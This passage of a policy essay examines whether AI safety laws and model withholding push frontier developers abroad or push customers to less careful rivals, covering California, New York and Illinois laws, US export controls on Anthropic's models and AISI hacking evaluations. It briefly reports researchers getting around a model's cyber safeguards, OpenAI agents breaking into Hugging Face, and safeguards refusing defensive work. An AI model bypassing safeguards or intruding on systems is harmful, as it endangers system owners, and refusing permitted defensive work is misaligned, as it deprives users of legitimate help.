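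A developer can keep some of the advantage even after a settlement. OpenAI told the British government that nobody can currently remove the patterns a model learned from a particular piece of data. A payment therefore compensates the owner but leaves the model as capable as before. An order to stop offering the model, like the one in Munich, takes away more of the developer's benefit.

The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books, and the judge in its case accepted this as fair use. A careful developer could have obtained many of the same books lawfully, so piracy may have saved Anthropic time and money without giving it much data that others couldn't get. But a careful developer has no lawful alternative when an owner refuses to license at any price, as some musicians might. Researchers could measure the advantage by comparing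 similar models trained with and without the disputed data.

The developers in these cases are American companies that were subject to American law when they did their copying, so none of them gained its advantage by moving abroad. They were careless about authors' rights, but that is weak evidence of how they handle dangerous capabilities.

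## State AI safety laws in the United States and the threat to leave

Most of the leading AI companies are in California, so a strict safety law there would show whether developers leave a place that regulates them. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed one, SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. Companies that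 rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

If a model caused harm or threatened public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state's attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction to stop a harmful activity.

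On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". These predictions concern staff, incorporation and product releases, and none of them by itself would shift AI development to less careful developers. An engineer who moves from San Francisco to Austin, for example, may keep working for the same company in the same way.

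Wiener called the threat a "tired argument", according to Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. In a press release reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, he pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, and that companies had not left the state over its privacy law despite similar warnings. The first point is a good answer to the threat of relocation, because a developer that moved to Texas would have owed the same duties as long as it kept selling in California, as with the Brussels effect. That point does not answer Lofgren's warning about withheld models, because a company could have escaped the bill by giving up its Californian customers. The privacy law is also a weak precedent, since it did not require safety work before a company could train or release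 a product.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public "a false sense of security". Because the bill never became law, nobody found out whether companies would have left California over it.

### The laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

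A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It counts only incidents in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

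The highest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. One such penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped both provisions in response to the bill's opponents.

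New York followed with the RAISE Act, which gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to supervise them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators softened this law as well, cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

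Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law follows the same template as the other two but adds compulsory audits. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors check whether a company complies with its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
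|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut down a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Duties for computing clusters | Yes | No | No | No |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Even John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, supports this approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency "the right starting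 point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

The Californian law also applies to fewer models and incidents than one might expect. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). The true number may be higher, since outsiders have to estimate how many operations were used and Anthropic expected the law to cover its own models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. A break-in by a model generally has to be reported only if it injures someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves the model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

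How demanding SB 53 becomes depends partly on decisions the state has yet to make. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including how detailed the frameworks must be and which companies the law should cover.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI, which had predicted departures in 2024, now supports the state laws. It has endorsed their common template as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that Illinois legislators copied the other two states partly because industry lobbyists urged them to. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the other technology companies that fought the Illinois bill.

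OpenAI's earlier warning may have been sincere despite its later support. In 2024 it objected mainly to a patchwork of state laws, and three nearly identical laws are much less of a patchwork. It also endorsed much lighter duties than the ones it had opposed. Its change of position shows that a large developer can accept SB 53, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done under SB 1047.

A company can praise a law and still move its staff, so office closures and hiring would be stronger evidence than statements, but they are also easy to misread. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and blamed a new state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. The next month he publicly supported SB 1047. A count of headquarters moves announced during the debate over the bill would include both of these, even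 though Musk supported it.

Texas also has no state income tax and much cheaper housing than San Francisco, and both attracted companies long before anyone proposed an AI safety law. Comparing large AI developers with other Californian software companies, which face the same taxes and rents but have no duties under SB 53, could help separate these motives from the effect of the law. If both groups move staff to Texas at the same rate, the safety law is probably not the reason. If only the AI developers move staff, and they do so faster after September 2025, the law becomes a plausible reason.

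If a developer sold a model in Nevada but not in California, that would be strong evidence that a Californian rule was the reason. The two states share a language and federal laws, and developers can serve both from the same data centres. A model's release in the United States but not in Europe is much weaker evidence that a European rule was the reason.

SB 53 gives companies little reason to move, because its definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where a company has its headquarters or trains its models. Dunne (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently coordinated set with the same scope and definitions, so moving to either of the other two states would be especially pointless. Even a company that refused to comply would probably spend less on a few $1 million penalties than on relocating a laboratory.

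Companies may also be waiting for the federal government to remove the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the ones it considers cumbersome. A developer that expects these efforts to succeed has little reason to pay for a move now, even if it dislikes the law, so staying in California doesn't necessarily show that it is satisfied with the state's rules.

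The state laws are weak evidence of what companies would do under heavy rules. Legislators weakened or dropped the provisions that companies fought hardest, so the laws now in force are largely ones that companies had already shown they could accept. Economists could observe the response to expensive drug regulation because Congress imposed it, whereas the expensive duties that prompted the threat to leave California never took effect. Illinois will provide slightly better evidence once its audits begin, but an audit of a company's own promises is still a light burden compared with a power to stop a release.

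### Anthropic's request for a stronger law

In September 2026 Newsom set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening California's AI safety laws. Anthropic replied with a letter dated 15 October, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report dangerous models to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene if a catastrophe seemed possible in the near term. The court could stop the model's developer from releasing it, using it internally or developing it further.

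Anthropic also wants outside auditors to work inside the leading AI companies. The companies would pay into a state-run fund so that no auditor depended on the company it was checking. Large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months. OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later. It supported auditors inside companies and controls for shutting models down, but not court orders against risky models.

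SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a similar power to seek injunctions. So two years after the veto, Anthropic, a company that the law regulates, was asking California to restore one of SB 1047's strongest provisions. Anthropic is evidently not using the threat of leaving to keep California's rules weak, though little can be inferred from its position about what OpenAI, Google or Meta would do under the same rule.

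Critics often suspect that large companies support regulation because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Some accused technology giants of drafting SB 1047, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Wiener answered that these companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", and an alliance backed by Meta and IBM did oppose it.

The suspicion doesn't fit SB 53 well, because companies with revenues below $500 million are exempt from most of its duties. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that the law covered too few small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The exemption could lead to displacement if customers switched to an exempt developer that takes less care, but the law's duties are so light that such a developer gains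 only a small advantage.

Anthropic could more plausibly gain an advantage over its large rivals. It told legislators in 2025 that SB 53 would formalise what it and several other developers already did. A company that already publishes detailed risk assessments has little extra work to do when they become compulsory, while a large rival with weaker practices has to catch up. In supporting the bill, Anthropic also warned that without it developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". On this view, a common rule reduces displacement because a careful company no longer loses customers to one that skips the work. The effect on Anthropic's rivals would be the same whether it is acting from self-interest, concern about safety or both.

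The power to seek court orders would test the threat to leave much more seriously than SB 53's modest penalties do, because a developer under an order could lose months of work on its most important model. The order could also cover internal use and further development, so the developer could not avoid it just by giving up Californian customers. It would have an incentive to move its researchers and training out of the reach of California's courts. Anthropic is making a similar case in Washington, where it has circulated a draft bill that gives the Commerce Department a role. If Congress adopted a rule of that kind, companies could not avoid it by moving to another state.

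## Whether a frontier developer could leave the United States

A developer can move from California to Texas without anyone's permission, but it would have to leave the country to escape federal jurisdiction. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop such a departure and probably would. If so, frontier developers could not use the threat of leaving to bargain against strict federal rules.

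The essay describes a hypothetical company that wants to get beyond the US government's reach. Renting servers abroad from Amazon or Microsoft would not be enough, because the government could still give orders to those companies, which are American. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. The most valuable part of that property is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's design, make up the working model.

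### The powers that could stop a departure

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover advanced AI chips. Moving a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it, so the government could stop a company from shipping its own servers to Canada. The president can change the list of controlled items without Congress's approval.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze money and other property, or block transactions, in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company that left all its chips in the United States would still have to pay foreign landlords and use foreign banks, and the president could block those transactions. People who break either set of rules can go to prison.

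Leaving in secret would be close to impossible. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would also face prosecution.

A company could instead write off its American assets and start again elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks it would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to refuse the company's new orders. The company would also lose its American investors, and it would struggle even to pay salaries because nearly every major international bank does business in the United States.

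The essay's claim that a president would use these powers is harder to prove. The essay compares a frontier developer's departure to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. It also cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and a Biden-era rule, since rescinded, that made companies keep at least half their computing power in the country. Moving to an ally might not help, because the United States has pressured allies before, for instance to make European companies respect its sanctions on Iran.

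### Objections to the argument

The US government has let Nvidia sell chips to China and has let American companies plan data centres in the Gulf, which makes it look less determined to keep AI at home. Redwood Research answers that chip sales leave the profits and jobs with American companies, and that the government can stop the sales later but could hardly force a company that had left to come back. This is a good answer about chip sales but is less convincing about the Gulf, because each large data centre there reduces what a developer would lose by leaving its American ones.

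The law is also less certain for model weights than for chips or money. The Biden-era rule would have put weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreigner access to the weights probably still counts as releasing controlled technology. But the emergency powers act does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a developer could argue that this includes models. Weights are also much easier to move than chips, since they are only a file.

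Even if no company can leave, fear of falling behind can still weaken a rule, as it did with Trump's order on testing models.

### Moving a little at a time

| What has to move | Main obstacle to a sudden move | A more gradual way |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls | Install new chips in foreign data centres |
| Money | Frozen assets and blocked transactions | Build up foreign subsidiaries and investors |
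| Model weights | Probably export controls | Train new models abroad |
| Staff | Few legal obstacles for individuals | Hire in foreign offices |

Redwood Research expects even a gradual move to provoke the government, and thinks a company would find it very hard to stop relying on American banks and cloud providers. This seems right for a company seeking complete independence. A developer that shifted half its training to the Gulf over five years would still need American permission for many of its chips.

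But a company can avoid a particular rule without complete independence. If Congress required a licence for every large training run on American soil, a developer could keep its headquarters in San Francisco and legally train its next model in a rented data centre in Abu Dhabi. The government could block the export of the chips, or Congress could extend the rule to training that American companies do abroad, but neither would happen automatically. After 1962, American drug companies similarly moved early trials and some factories abroad while remaining American. The essay therefore gives strong reasons to doubt that a frontier developer will leave altogether, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it will move some of its training abroad.

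Researchers can also leave one by one to join or start a company abroad. Mistral, for example, was founded in France by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers. Redwood Research doubts that researchers' knowledge alone is enough to compete with the leading American companies. If it were, foreign competitors would displace those companies, which would not themselves have moved abroad.

### The dispute with the Department of War

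Talk of a frontier developer actually leaving the United States began in 2026, with Anthropic. In a dispute with the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the company had rejected the government's conditions on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered the government to cancel all its contracts with Anthropic. DW's *AI* (2026), published on 12 March, reports that a politician from Germany's governing Social Democrats saw this as a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to bring the company to Europe.

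In this dispute, Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions that the government, its biggest potential customer, objected to. If the company had left the United States over this, it would have done so to stay more careful than the government wanted. People who warn about leakage usually imagine a company leaving a careful government's jurisdiction to take more risks.

### The plan to vet new models

In early May the New York Times reported that Trump was considering a government veto over new models before their release. The head of a taxpayers' lobby group objected that such a veto would repeat the FDA's mistakes, in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). Later that month the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing of an order, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive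 Order*, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted to cut the draft order's 90-day review to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order that Trump signed on 2 June sets out a voluntary 30-day review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A clause in the Federal Register text prohibits reading this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing. An official confirmed in August that the detailed framework was finished but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

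### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. A source told Axios that Anthropic had completed the government's tests and had approval to release Fable, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*.

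Three days later, at 1 p.m., officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models, and a letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it disagreed with the decision but was complying. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it cut off access for everyone.

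The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told members of Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

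On 26 June the department allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn it quickly about serious new ways around its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to DW.

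The episode was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to foreigners from all countries. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

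Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights. The government could argue that providing answers still counts as an export, because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of them, a technique called distillation. This argument is unconvincing, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, because the export rules treat a similar case differently. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

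These doubts would help a departing company less than they help customers. A developer that moved to Vienna would have to take its weights there, and moving weights is much more like an ordinary export than answering a question is. In practice, the government also did not need a secure legal basis to stop a commercial product worldwide in an afternoon. The company obeyed before any court had looked at the order. That supports Redwood Research's view that the government could act in time to prevent a departure.

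### Austria's invitation

Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, proposed in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that the EU consider hosting Anthropic. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, dated 28 June, describes the proposal as an attempt to counter the American restrictions on foreign users. Pröll acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the idea unrealistic because of Anthropic's patriotic outlook and the risk of retaliation from the Trump administration. On 14 July Anthropic appeared before a European Parliament committee that wanted to discuss American control over access to frontier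 models, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

The proposal reverses the usual warning that strict European rules will drive AI companies to the more permissive United States. The United States had no general licensing law for AI, and the president's order had just disclaimed any intention of creating one. The EU had the much stricter AI Act. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, argues that Europe's legal stability had begun to look like an advantage. Companies can plan for a strict law if they know what it requires. Anthropic had passed the US government's tests, according to the source who spoke to Axios, but still lost its product three days after launch.

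Moving to Austria would have added few duties for Anthropic under the AI Act, which already applies to every model the company sells in Europe. The work would have gone to a place with stricter written rules, so the move would not have been the kind of leakage that opponents of regulation fear. It is still unclear whether European enforcement will be more predictable, because the Commission received its main powers over these models only in August.

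The companies asked for better rules at home. In its statement on the withdrawal, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a process set out in law. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted a fixed review process instead of case-by-case decisions. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico the administration's improvised oversight did more damage than anything its predecessor had proposed. Many in the industry had supported Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone.

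### Trump's threat to tax foreign data centres

On 20 November Trump told reporters that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. He immediately corrected himself and said they could, but would have to pay "a tremendous tax". He named a planned project in Finland that he would not allow to proceed, and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials about the policy (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He explained that China would otherwise "take all of them".

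Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) points out that Trump did not explain what legal authority he would use for the tax, and that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centres abroad. A tax might be harder to defend in court than a ban. Redwood Research argues that a ruling against Trump's tariffs does not threaten the power to block a developer's departure, because tariffs are taxes and not absolute restrictions. By the same reasoning, a tax on foreign data centres would be vulnerable if the president based it on his emergency powers.

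Carrying out Trump's threat would make gradual relocation much more expensive. A developer that trained in Finland to avoid an American licence would pay the tax even if it did not want to leave the United States. The threat is also some evidence of the political will that Redwood Research describes, although Trump wanted to keep jobs and a lead over China, not to supervise dangerous training.

Local opposition to data centres also gives US companies a reason to build abroad. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, describe towns across the United States turning against data centres, partly because of rising electricity prices. If companies respond by building more of them abroad, the number of foreign data centres will rise for reasons unrelated to AI safety rules.

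### Where the computing power and staff are

Toma writes that the United States "controls" roughly three quarters of the world's frontier AI computing power and that Europe's share is a small fraction, but he gives no source for either figure. "Controls" could include servers that American companies own in other countries, so the share on American soil may be smaller. Redwood Research believes that almost all of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's AI data centres are in the United States. It relies partly on where companies plan to build, and says it found no good estimate of where each frontier developer's computing power is.

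Both sources support the conclusion that a developer moving abroad now would leave most of its computing power behind, but they are too imprecise to show a gradual move. If a developer went from training 5 percent of its models abroad to 15 percent, a national share of about three quarters might hardly change. Measuring relocation would require figures for each company and each large training run.

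Staff are even harder to locate, and a foreign office such as OpenAI's in London may employ few researchers. A count of employees by country would also not identify foreigners working in America. They matter because export rules can treat showing them controlled technology as sending it to their home country. The June letter initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its newest models. A longer ban could push researchers out of the country even if their employer stayed.

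### What European start-ups say about leaving

People who claim that regulation drives AI companies away often cite surveys of European start-ups. In a survey by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, nearly four in ten start-ups said they would consider leaving Europe to grow, as did more than half of the fastest-growing ones. Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave these figures to Reuters in October (Yasmin and Sophia (2026), in *Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI*).

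The survey asked whether companies would consider leaving Europe, not whether they had left or would move to the United States. AWS sells computing services to these companies and would benefit from lighter rules. Randery named regulation, a shortage of funding and a shortage of skills as causes, but the survey figures she quoted do not show how many companies would leave because of each.

She said that European businesses could spend as much as 40 cents of every euro on compliance instead of technology. That figure is a maximum for businesses in general, not just AI start-ups, and it doesn't separate the AI Act from tax, employment or data protection law. She also said start-ups were reconsidering where to be because "they want funding and support, and they're not getting enough funding here."

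Moving helps a European start-up with funding much more than with regulation. A start-up that moves from Berlin to San Francisco gets closer to American investors, and Toma reports that private investment in AI is nearly ten times as high in the United States as in the EU. But the company must still follow European AI and data protection law unless it gives up its European customers, which may be easier for a young company with few of them than for OpenAI. Moving may also help if the company lacks experienced AI engineers, but not if its European customers lack staff trained to use its products.

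A more useful survey would ask founders who have already left Europe whether American levels of funding alone, or American rules alone, would have kept them there. It would also ask what kind of AI they build. Most start-ups do not train frontier models, so even if many left, Europe would mainly lose jobs and tax revenue, and little of the most dangerous work would move.

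## Models held back for safety, and what rival developers did

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of displacement, in which a less careful rival gains what a careful developer gives up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview and several rival models the same hacking tests, so its results show how soon the rivals caught up.

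### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain important software to fix such flaws first. Before selling a model like this to everyone, it also needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous answers.

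Anthropic gave access to its Claude Mythos preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and its competitor Google, and to more than 40 other organisations. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Participants shared up to $100 million of free use and then had to pay, so Anthropic did not give up all its income from the model.

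Anthropic expected other developers, including some less committed to safety, to build similar models before long. It was trying to give defenders a head start before that happened.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public just over two weeks later. AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The table adds results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

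| Model | Announced or released in 2026 | Complete takeovers in ten attempts | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 7 April | 3 | Selected organisations |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Not announced separately | 6 | Selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | 3 | The public, with safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 1 | The public |

Each model made only ten attempts, so the difference between three takeovers and six could easily be due to chance. On AISI's six longest single tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are little evidence of how either model would perform against well-protected companies. They show, however, that OpenAI had a model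 of roughly similar ability within weeks.

Defenders had much longer to prepare for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download these models, run them privately and remove their safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Seven months is a fair estimate of the head start because Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities*.

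The seven months matter more for safety than the two weeks, because OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.5's users, block accounts or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copies of Kimi that people have downloaded.

### What OpenAI and the Chinese developers restricted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, but gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, only to defenders of critical infrastructure whom it had vetted (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*). A source familiar with the model told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

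Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the government's export controls interrupted access to both. The two companies therefore differed mainly in timing. For nearly seven weeks, OpenAI sold the public a model close to the one Anthropic was withholding. Some of Anthropic's customers may have switched to OpenAI as a result, but test results don't measure how many. Anthropic's restraint did not lead OpenAI to develop GPT-5.5, since that work must have begun well before 7 April.

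It is also debatable whether switching to OpenAI in those weeks would have meant choosing a less careful company. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. If OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, Anthropic gave up sales for little benefit. But a few weeks without a disaster are weak evidence that the safeguards were good enough, because attackers need time to learn what a new tool can do and victims may take months to notice a break-in.

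OpenAI became more cautious later in the year. In August it paused GPT-6 Astra because the model had triggered its safety protocols, then released it about a month later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework (InfoQ, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*). Only a limited group of testers could use Astra's strongest hacking tools (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). At the end of September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic's example, since Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access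 to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, connects the limits on Astra to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

Some Chinese developers also showed restraint. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing its weights by about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. It also planned a trusted access programme for the most sensitive functions. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. In October Moonshot went further and deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

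These measures had limited effect. Even after Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and called its safeguards weak. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but outsiders can download the model and check the claim. Even so, a company that wanted only to exploit Anthropic's restraint would have had no reason to delay its own model or make it less capable.

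### A defender who switched

The best-documented switch to a less restricted model came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate, but safeguards made American frontier models refuse to help, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This meets the main test for displacement, because the restriction led the customer to change supplier. The harm was small, since the work was defensive, but the case shows that crude safeguards can block the people they are meant to protect. Anthropic's expanded verification programme, which since October has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, might prevent such cases.

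Most customers who choose Chinese models probably do so because of price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that moves to DeepSeek to save that much would have moved even if Anthropic had released every model, so it should not count towards the leakage rate.

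### Safety promises that depend on rivals

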